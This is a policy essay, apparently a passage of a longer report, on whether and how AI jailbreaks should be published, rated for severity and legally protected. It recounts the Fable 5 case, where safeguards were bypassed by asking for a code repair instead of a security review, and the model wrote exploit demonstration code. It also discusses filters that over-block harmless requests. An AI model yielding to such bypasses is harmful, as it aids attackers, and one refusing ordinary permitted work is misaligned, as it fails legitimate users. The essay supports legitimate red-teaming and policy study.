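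On the available evidence, a short embargo seems justified for a universal jailbreak that still works on a hosted model and gets highly dangerous help with weapons or cyberattacks. An embargo is much harder to justify for a minor variation on an old prompt, because the attackers Google observed in 2025 gained nothing from such variations and developers that keep up with public attacks should already be testing against them.

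### Open-weight models

An embargo cannot protect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but publication can help the people who run those copies defend themselves. A business can put a classifier in front of its own copy, but it will know to do so only if it learns about the attack.

Published attacks can also help people who retrain models for their own purposes. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards this way, and standard tests often missed the change. Users could check for this by running a public set of attacks before and after retraining. They would need the actual prompts or code, because a general description of the weakness would not give them a test.

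Open-weight models also limit how much an attacker gains by jailbreaking a hosted one. If a free model with its safeguards removed gives equally good answers, the jailbreak adds only convenience. The Centre for Future Generations quotes a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about five to 22 months, depending on the task. A jailbreak for the newest closed model could therefore unlock something that no downloadable model offered.

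By this reasoning, publishing a jailbreak is most dangerous soon after a company releases a more capable model, and becomes less dangerous as open-weight models catch up. An embargo of a few weeks would cover only a small part of that period, which is a reason to judge each jailbreak by what it unlocks as well as its age. However, the estimate is old, and it measured general ability, while a model that matches a rival at mathematics or programming can still be worse at helping with a pathogen.

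The Centre for Future Generations wrote in 2025 that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The warning is fair because the models were less capable then and developers have no records of what users do with models they run privately. Tech Against Terrorism does not want to ban open models, even though they did poorly in its tests. It would intervene where people evaluate and distribute the models, since that is the last point at which anyone can decide what to release.

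### The cost of stricter filters

Developers can respond to a published attack by blocking more requests, including some from legitimate users. CNAS writes that developers often have to overcorrect to withstand the newest attacks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

A filter that wrongly blocks a small percentage of harmless requests can still affect many people, because harmless requests vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a hypothetical service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. If a new filter catches 90 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it stops about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 111 for every attack it catches. If it wrongly blocks only 0.01%, it stops about 100, or roughly one for every attack. A company that announces it has blocked a published jailbreak should therefore also state how many more harmless requests its filter now blocks.

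Bandcampro claimed to be an authorized tester, and Google observed state-linked hackers who claimed to be auditing a device. A classifier trained to discount such claims will also obstruct real testers, because attackers and testers can send the same words. Real testers are among the defenders that publication is meant to help.

More training on text will not fully solve this, because the text can't establish who the user is or whether the owner of the target system has agreed to the test. The developer has to find that out another way. CNAS lists access by verified identity among the possible responses to a serious jailbreak. Verification would spare vetted professionals most of the mistaken refusals, but it would help students and hobbyists less, since they have no employer to vouch for them. Attackers could also get around it by stealing a verified user's account, much as the criminals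 in Anthropic's September cases stole access keys.

### How to measure the effect of a release

Case reports cannot establish how much publication helps attackers, because they cover only people whom investigators caught and rarely show where those people learned the technique or what they would have done without it. Comparing misuse before and after the release of particular tools would be much more informative.

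Researchers would choose a set of jailbreak prompts and programs with known release dates. Developers would search their logs for each one in the weeks before and after release, recording how many accounts tried it, how many succeeded and what they obtained. Researchers would also need to track similar attacks that stayed private over the same weeks, because a new model or news coverage can increase jailbreak attempts on its own. If attempts with a released jailbreak rose while other attempts fell by the same amount, attackers probably just switched methods.

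Some released jailbreaks affect several companies, only some of which the researcher warned in advance. The difference in successful misuse between the warned and unwarned companies is a rough measure of what the warning achieved. It is rough because researchers are more likely to warn companies with good security teams and reporting channels.

A laboratory trial could isolate how much capability a published jailbreak tool adds. Volunteers with different levels of skill would attempt a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. Half, chosen at random, would receive the tool, while the others would have only search engines and ordinary access to the same models. The researchers would record both whether the model answered and whether each person finished the task, since an answer adds little if the person can't use it.

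Researchers need to run a matching experiment on defenders. They would give a developer one example of a new attack, then five, then 25. After each batch, they would measure how often unseen variations of the attack still worked, how many harmless requests the updated filter refused and how many hours the update took. The results would replace guesswork about how long an embargo should last and indicate whether a developer needs the full attack code or only a few samples.

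AI companies hold most of the records needed to tell whether publication helps attackers more than defenders, and they have little incentive to reveal how often their safeguards fail. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would publish statistics that cover the defenders' side reasonably well. An independent party would still need access to the companies' logs to measure the attackers' side, and there are no central logs for open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

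## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

Nobody has run those experiments yet, but officials and companies still have to decide how to respond to each reported jailbreak. In June 2026 the US government thought one was serious enough to restrict two AI models. The developer called it minor, and an outside expert who had read the evidence thought it wasn't a jailbreak. They had no agreed scale for comparing their judgments.

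### Fable 5 goes offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

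US officials heard about this within days. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too, and that the Commerce Department stepped in when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. On 12 June the department issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that the ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

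The administration made a short public case, describing the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the company had received only "verbal evidence". Officials may have known things they could not share, but outsiders had very little information for judging how serious the jailbreak was.

The directive restricted access to the models. It did not, as Anthropic and Greenberg Traurig describe it, require the Amazon researchers to stay silent or bar anyone from publishing the technique. It hampered research indirectly, because once Anthropic switched off Fable 5, outsiders could no longer check whether the technique worked.

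On 26 June the government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

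Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. If its testers did rate the old safeguards that highly, they were in effect disagreeing with the department's decision of 12 June, though they may not have had a chance to test anything before then.

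### Three readings of one report

Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, says she was the only outside expert to read the report behind the ban. Techzine reports that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security flaws but repaired the same code when asked. After a few more steps, it says, the model wrote scripts to test the repair. The flaws were already publicly known. Moussouris regards this as standard defensive work and says no jailbreak occurred. She and more than a hundred other cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions. She also warned that the ban would hurt defenders more than attackers, who could turn to open-weight and Chinese models that it did not cover.

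Anthropic accepted that someone had bypassed its safeguards but argued that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

These tests are good evidence about the outputs in the report but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have made Fable 5 produce something more dangerous with different code. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to a Mythos-class model, but the company ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake.

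The disagreement is partly about what the safeguards were for. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and considers a jailbreak minor if it only unblocks requests within the margin. On that view, the Amazon researchers had unblocked only such requests.

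But Anthropic also published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop. It rated finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, and "exploit development" as high-risk work that it expected to block. The demonstration code looks more like exploit development. So one could fairly argue that one of the outputs was a genuine jailbreak by Anthropic's own rules, and just as fairly that it did no harm, because any of the weaker models could have written it.

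### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July even though the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks for it in testing. Going by the available descriptions, these jailbreaks were broader than the Fable 5 technique and unlocked more, yet there was no known order to take the model offline. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited GPT-5.6 Sol as the latest advanced model to help with cyberattacks after being jailbroken.

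OpenAI had the institute's findings before release, while officials learned of Anthropic's problem after the public already had the model. OpenAI had also chosen a staggered release, which Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* attributes to alarm over what had happened to Fable 5.

The best defense of the government's decision is that Fable 5's safeguards blocked access to more dangerous capabilities than other models have. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Techzine considered the American response excessive, but also quoted a claim that the National Security Agency (NSA) had used Mythos to break into classified systems in hours. An official who had heard that might reasonably treat a small weakness in the safeguards as a warning of a larger one.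 That concern was a reason to test the model urgently and might have justified a short suspension during testing, but it did not establish that the weakness was large.

Independent tests later that month found no difference between the two models. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

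The UK institute's success with GPT-5.6 is consistent with this, because its experts had privileged access and FAR.AI used only a basic set of public methods. Someone limited to those methods would have struggled with either model, but a skilled team could evidently break at least one. Anyone rating a jailbreak therefore has to specify which kind of attacker the rating applies to.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

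Days after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a rating system it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes. One is capability gain, which is measured against tools such as vulnerability scanners, public exploit code and other models. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work or significantly speeds up experts, and if misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if many of the model's answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

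Breadth measures how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponization measures how much effort and skill with language models a person who already has the technique needs to turn it into an attack. Discoverability measures how easily a person could get the technique.

The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, which is the minimum for the final rating. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise the rating: the model has revealed an especially dangerous flaw in widely used software, the developer cannot fix the weakness soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another known problem. The minimum prevents a company from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one, but it doesn't prevent the company from scoring the axes too leniently. Capability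 gain in particular leaves plenty of room for judgment.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal. The same ability gives an attacker nothing today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

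If Anthropic's tests are right, Fable 5's reported jailbreak would presumably score CJS-0 on this rule. Anthropic thus proposed a scale whose most important question it had just answered in its own favor. That is a good reason to have somebody else apply the scale, but the question still matters, because a government that shuts down a model to deny attackers a capability needs to know whether they already have it.

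*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the examples at either end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### Two other sets of criteria

Ben Hayum had proposed a different set of four axes a few days earlier, in his CNAS article on the Fable 5 case. Universality is how broadly a jailbreak works, from one prompt to several fields. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting content is, with low ratings for capabilities already available elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

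Anthropic's draft does not rate depth separately, although a model that does more of the attack by itself would score higher on ease of weaponization. Depth seems worth recording on its own because it can change. The UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 reached agent tasks only after some days, so a rating from the first day would soon have been out of date.

Hayum does not assign points or say how to combine the axes. If millions of people have copied a prompt that reveals only what a search engine would, it ranks high on diffusion and low on unlocks, and an official would have to weigh one against the other. Anthropic's rule gives that prompt a definite rating of CJS-0. Hayum's axes have the advantage of applying as readily to biological or chemical weapons, which Anthropic's scale does not attempt to cover, as to hacking.

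Anthropic has not replaced its draft with a final version. The nearest thing to a successor is the Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, from November 2026, which Kumari also says covers only cybersecurity safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Tom's Hardware calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's proposal but has no confirmation that the company, a founding member of the Forum, helped write it.

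| | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| Range of uses | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| Length and autonomy of the task | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| Availability | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
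| Result | Level 0 to 4, which raters may only raise | No formula | Low to critical |

The Forum scores each component from 0 to 3. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model is about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards. A 3 for scope means the technique works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyber activity, such as discovering vulnerabilities and writing malware.

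### One technique, scored twice

Suppose a tester with privileged access finds a technique that gets a new model to write exploits no other available model can write. It works on several types of vulnerability, but only in the hands of someone skilled at prompting. The tester tells the developer and nobody else. A month later, somebody posts a finished prompt online that works on the first try. Anthropic's draft would treat the two situations like this:

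| Axis | While confidential | After the prompt appears online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High |
| Breadth | Moderate | Moderate |
| Ease of weaponization | Low, because the user needs skill and many attempts | High, because the prompt works on the first try |
| Discoverability | 0, because a trusted reporter has kept it secret | Full score, because anyone can find it |

The total rises even though the model has not changed. Whether the level also rises depends on how close the first total was to the next band. On the other two sets of criteria, the technique moves from the bottom to the top of the range for availability. CNAS's diffusion axis runs from a single sophisticated team to an openly published prompt, and the Forum's ease of discovery runs from 0 for an attack that requires elevated access to 3 for one anybody can look up.

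If ordinary models can write the same exploits a year later, the capability gain is zero and so is the CJS level, even if the prompt is on thousands of websites by then. Publication raises a jailbreak's severity only while the jailbreak offers something attackers cannot get elsewhere.

Counting availability is sensible because more people can misuse a public prompt than a secret one, but it also creates awkward incentives. Anthropic intends to use the scale to calibrate its response, so a researcher whose private report receives a low rating and a slow answer could get a faster answer by posting the prompt. A developer can also keep the score low by requiring the researcher to stay silent. Developers could reduce both problems by scoring each report twice, once at the prompt's current availability and once as if it were already public, and setting their deadlines by the second score.

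Anthropic's draft gives a score of 0 to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, which also assumes that nobody else has found it. The draft gives the maximum score to a technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public". The Fable 5 technique arguably fits both descriptions, since Amazon's researchers had reported it privately and it amounted to asking for a repair instead of a review. The higher score seems right here, because a reporter's discretion does not stop other people from finding the same technique.

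Severity is also hard to rate when one prompt jailbreaks several companies' models. Each company could point to the others' jailbroken models and claim that the jailbreak of its own model gives attackers nothing new. Tom's Hardware lists models with weaker safeguards among the alternatives that can lower a score. This accurately reflects what attackers can do, but it lets the least careful developer lower the severity scores of everyone else's jailbreaks. A rater could avoid this by leaving out of the comparison any model that is still vulnerable to the same technique.

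Anthropic's draft also adds the axes together with no upper limit tied to capability gain, so a jailbreak that gives attackers only a slight advantage can get most of its points for being broad, easy to use and well known. The Forum's framework appears to correct this by using capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores, which would limit how much wide publication could raise the rating of a nearly useless jailbreak.

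### Leaving it to the developer

A developer can usually reproduce a reported jailbreak faster than anyone else, and only the developer can search its logs for people who have already used the jailbreak. Anthropic has promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe class, it says it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of that class, a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, sets a very high bar.

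The developer has a conflict of interest because it is rating its own product. A high score may lead to bad publicity, lost sales or a government order, and the developer also decides what counts as confirmation. Working with other companies on the scale helps only a little, because they have the same interest in low scores.

These are decent reasons for the developer to assess the jailbreak first and start on a fix, and for someone else to make the assessment that the public and the government rely on.

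### An independent rater

To judge severity, an independent body would need the prompt, the model's answers, access to the model with and without its safeguards, and people who can assess the quality of an exploit. None of the outsiders in the Fable 5 case had all of these. Moussouris had read the report, but the model was offline by the time she spoke about it. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could take on this role if someone built it.

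FAR.AI's tests suggest that outsiders could at least measure availability without a developer's help. Other testers can check the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with a fixed set of public methods, and that figure is easier to defend than a rater's opinion that a technique would be "hard to find". But it only measures the cost for skilled testers, not what an attacker gains from the answers.

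An independent rater with no power over companies could still have published a severity score in June 2026. That would have made it harder for Anthropic to understate the problem and for the Commerce Department to overstate it.

### Three roles for the government

Governments have the power to restrict a model, and they may know from intelligence work which attackers are trying to use it. They also handle secrets routinely, so a researcher can give them a dangerous jailbreak with less risk of a leak. But they may not explain their decisions. In June the government used a legal power that no one had used for this purpose before, on evidence it did not publish, and took 18 days to reverse the decision.

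On 2 June, a week before the release of Fable 5, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Anthropic, section 2(d) of the order provides for several agencies to share a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic had worked with the government on the approach behind the order, and on 30 June it promised to take part in the clearinghouse.

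The clearinghouse's name suggests that it handles software flaws, which would include the vulnerabilities a jailbroken model finds but not necessarily the jailbreak itself. Anthropic does not describe it as grading jailbreaks. The company separately promised to tell "appropriate government counterparts" about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing, but it did not name an office that would receive the reports. The Commerce Department responded to the Amazon report with export controls.

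Hayum proposes filling that gap with a permanent process run by CAISI and the NSA. The agencies would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and variations on them, and test them against models from across the industry. They would then rate the severity, inform the rest of the government and match the response to the rating. CNAS lists possible responses ranging from fixing the individual jailbreak, through broader changes to safeguards and checks on users' identity, to cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defenses, which would be useful even if the jailbreak had no quick fix. CAISI and the NSA would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

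Testing across the industry would have answered the main question about Fable 5, because Anthropic used such testing to find that weaker models could do the same things. The process is only a think tank's recommendation, and Hayum does not set a deadline for the rating or say whether the government would have to publish it. If the rating were secret, people outside the government could not tell whether it was better reasoned than the June decision.

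Congress could give some of this a legal basis. US Senator Mark Warner's proposed *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* defines an AI security vulnerability to include attacks designed to circumvent a model's safety mechanisms. This covers jailbreaks far more clearly than European law does. The text leaves the bill number and committee blank, and it has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

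The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST. Several agencies would choose members, and outside experts with and without ties to developers would also serve. Members would have to disclose their financial interests and stay out of decisions that benefit their employers. The board would develop tests to determine which capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. These tests could give people who rate jailbreaks a common standard for the hardest of Anthropic's four axes, though the board would not rate individual jailbreaks itself.

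NIST would also set up a voluntary system for companies, civil society groups and academic researchers to report incidents in confidence, and a public database of the important ones. Under the Senate bill, an event can count as an incident without an attack if it "materially increases" the ability to manipulate an AI system in order to undermine its security, so publishing a working jailbreak could count. NIST would have 180 days to issue nonbinding guidance on when an increase is material. In practice, that guidance might become another severity scale on which a jailbreak's rating depends on whether it has been published.

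The bill would require developers of frontier models to give the NSA access at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day if they did not correct a violation. For Fable 5, that would have meant access by 19 May. The bill lists the model's parameters and the software needed to run it, but does not expressly mention separate classifiers, which the Amazon researchers bypassed. Anthropic's voluntary promise to the government is better on this point because it covers both models and safeguards before release.

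Both Hayum and Warner give the NSA a large part, which creates a conflict of interest within the government. The agency protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and a jailbreak could help it do that. An agency that wanted to keep a jailbreak for its own use would have a reason to rate it low and leave it unfixed, just as a developer has a reason to underrate one to avoid publishing it. Agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw they have found or keep it for their own use. The Senate bill would have them examine within 90 days whether that process can also handle AI vulnerabilities.

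CAISI has less of this conflict and already tests models, so it is probably the better choice to produce the rating, with the NSA contributing what it knows about attackers. When the government issues an order as drastic as the one in June, it should also have to state its score for capability gain and name the tools it used for comparison. If it had done so then, Anthropic could have answered with its tests on weaker models, and CAISI could have repeated those tests while the model was still offline.

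## Do protections for testing also cover publishing?

Outsiders who want to rate a jailbreak have to try it on the model, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service. The developer can close the tester's account and might sue. Many researchers argue that this risk deters useful work, and prosecutors, companies and lawmakers have offered or proposed protections for people who test systems in good faith.

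After finding a jailbreak, a researcher may report it to the developer, publish the result, or release a tool that lets other people repeat it. A promise not to sue over testing is of little help to a researcher threatened with legal action over code they released afterwards, so it matters which of these acts a protection covers.

### Does legal risk deter research?

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies and described what happened to researchers who tested their models. The terms of popular systems prohibited jailbreaking and let developers close accounts without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. To the team's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended the account of at least one person doing public-interest research, Midjourney most often.

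The team withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it does describe one case, which concerns copyright. An artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning. The suspensions came without refunds and soon cost him hundreds of dollars. Opening new accounts was difficult because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

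There is less evidence about lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues cite software researchers who had faced legal action under computer crime law, and OpenAI's allegation that the New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made that allegation while defending itself against a lawsuit by the newspaper, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat an academic who reported a jailbreak.

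The paper also reports that researchers did not know whether companies would accept the release of findings, methods or working exploits, so some shared their results only with close contacts. Others had reason to study milder attacks, which seemed less likely to cause trouble. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and the paper acknowledges that they leave out people who had given up on such research. That omission could make the problem look smaller than it is. But people who write a paper asking for protection may have had worse experiences than most.

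More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. The letter is good evidence that the worry was widespread, but it doesn't show how much research was never done as a result.

Fear has not stopped researchers from releasing attack code, since most of the jailbreak benchmarks Chu and colleagues examined had public repositories. But it may have changed which models they attack. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers liked Meta's Llama models partly because they could test a downloaded copy without risking an account. OpenAI's models were popular too, and the company often enforced its rules loosely. If closed models are riskier to test, the public learns less about the products most people use.

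### What developers promise

In 2024 several companies had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow every rule and still lose protection because the company disliked the findings. After reading an early draft of the safe-harbor paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the paper described the scope as still somewhat ambiguous.

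According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, usage policies still prohibited probing for harmful outputs in August 2026. Researchers therefore usually need an exception, which companies grant through particular programs.

CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes how tightly OpenAI and Anthropic controlled such research in January 2026. OpenAI chose members of its testing network from applicants and commissioned the tests itself. Some members contributed as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers could apply to a separate program on safety and misuse. These programs help the people they admit, but the company decides which critics to admit.

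Anthropic's disclosure policy covers publication more directly. Anthropic expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and to keep it from the public and third parties until there has been "notice". It also says it supports researchers' right to disclose their findings and asks only to coordinate the timing. This is fairly generous for publishing a result, but the passages CyberScoop quotes do not distinguish a written account from working code, so it is unclear whether that right extends to a tool.

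The policy applies to technical flaws in Anthropic's own systems. For jailbreaks, the company's open cyber program allows publication, but its biology bounty does not. If one prompt works for both cyber and biology requests, a researcher's right to publish it may depend on which program they joined.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and lets victims sue. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people under it for good-faith security research.

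The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The researcher must try to avoid harming anyone and use the resulting information "primarily to promote security or safety".

The policy covers finding a jailbreak only if the jailbreak counts as a security flaw. A prompt that makes an AI agent leak a customer's files surely does, but one that makes a chatbot praise a terrorist group may not. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI.

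Reporting a flaw privately easily fits the definition. Publishing can fit too, because the definition does not require secrecy. However, a prosecutor could consider what the researcher released when deciding whether the purpose was safety. A paper with success rates and advice for defenders is better evidence of good faith than an unexplained prompt for making weapons.

The policy does not address distributing tools. It defines research as a way of accessing a computer, so it does not cover someone who uploads a script without attacking any system. For the same reason, that person probably does not commit the law's main offense. The legal risk would come from other laws, such as those against supplying criminal tools.

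The policy also guides only federal prosecutors, so a developer can still sue and a state or foreign prosecutor can still bring charges. Longpre and colleagues write that reliable protection from criminal liability may need a statute. They note that in some places it can be illegal to knowingly ask a model for certain material, particularly images and video, even to test its safeguards.

### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

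With no further guidance from the department, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for companies to adopt, on 20 January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, and make limited exceptions to its terms of service. It also promises to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorized work.

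Unlike the Justice Department's policy, this safe harbor clearly covers jailbreaks. HackerOne lists "safety bypasses" alongside unintended outputs and unreliable behavior. It recommends that the two sides try to agree on whether someone acted in good faith, rather than leaving the company to decide alone. If they cannot agree, they should look to established practice. This is a clear improvement on the "sole discretion" clauses of 2024, although HackerOne's guidance names no arbitrator. HackerOne also says a company should not withdraw the protection retroactively.

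HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default in new programs, but companies must opt in to its AI safe harbor. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that alone does not mean it has adopted the AI safe harbor. Adopting it does not change a program's scope, so a company can display the badge while excluding its most important model from testing.

The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts it for a customer-service chatbot built on another company's model, and a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on both the chatbot and the underlying model. The bank has promised not to sue over its chatbot and to support the researcher if the model's developer objects, but it cannot stop the developer from closing the researcher's account or suing. A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak that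 affects five companies would need such a promise from each of them.

HackerOne's announcement and guidance cover finding a jailbreak and disclosing it responsibly to the organization. Neither mentions publishing the jailbreak or distributing attack code. A researcher could argue that publishing after a fix is part of good-faith research, since established practice in computer security allows it, but would have to make that argument after the company had complained. A careful researcher would get the company's written agreement on what to publish and when.

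### The American ban on bypassing digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bans circumventing technological measures, such as a film's encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. It also bans supplying tools for doing so.

The ban on tools applies to anyone who makes, offers to the public, provides or otherwise traffics in a technology that meets at least one of three conditions: its main purpose is circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or the supplier markets it for circumvention. The ban applies even if the supplier gives the tool away and doesn't want anyone to infringe copyright.

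A developer might try to apply both bans to jailbreaks. An AI model runs as a computer program, and copyright protects computer programs. If the model's safeguards controlled access to that program, using a jailbreak could count as circumvention, and posting the prompt or code could count as supplying a tool for it.

#### What the exemptions allow

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. Tucker Law's *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) explains that this process determines who may circumvent access controls for specified lawful purposes. The exemptions do not apply to the ban on tools, and the statute expressly prevents people from using them as a defense to it.

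The exemption for good-faith security research lets a qualifying researcher break an access control, but not publish a program that breaks it. A researcher can describe the flaw in a paper, but the legal difficulty grows as the description gets closer to working software.

A permanent exception in section 1201 allows some security-testing tools, but only for testing that the computer's owner or operator has authorized. This suggests that a company that adopts HackerOne's safe harbor may give that authorization for its own systems. But the tool's sole purpose must be authorized testing, and someone who posts an attack kit for anyone to download cannot ensure that.

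#### Why the Copyright Office refused an AI exemption

The last round of rulemaking included a petition to exempt research into the trustworthiness of generative AI, including bias. The exemption would also have covered sharing findings and techniques, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Justice Department supported extending the exemptions to researchers who test AI for bias, as HackerOne (2025) later reminded the White House science office. Longpre, Klyman and the Hacking Policy Council's Harley Geiger met the Copyright Office in August 2024 and asked for protection beyond security and safety, according to the council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024).

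Shira Perlmutter, the Register, recommended refusing the petition. According to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, she acknowledged that the research was important but said the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their online platforms, so an exemption from copyright law "would not ameliorate their concerns". A company could keep a tester banned whatever the Librarian decided. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgment on whether the research was good policy.

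The Copyright Office's reasoning helped researchers more than the result did. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Office concluded that several common techniques do not, on their own, violate section 1201, including using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards and creating new accounts after research has led to trouble with an old one. This is probably because a logged-in user already has access to the program, and a jailbreak changes only its output.

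If using a prompt circumvents nothing, the prompt cannot be a tool for circumvention, so people who publish it are protected too. An exemption would have allowed researchers to use jailbreaks without settling whether they could distribute them, so on this point the refusal may have protected publishers more than granting the petition could have.

But the Register's reasoning does not bind a court in a lawsuit between a developer and a researcher, and it concerns these techniques "alone". Code that also breaks encryption or gets past a login to copy a model's parameters would be much closer to what Congress meant the law to cover. The conclusion also does not affect terms of service or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* welcomes the reduced legal risk but says the ruling falls short of the full protection its supporters wanted.

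#### The 2027 round

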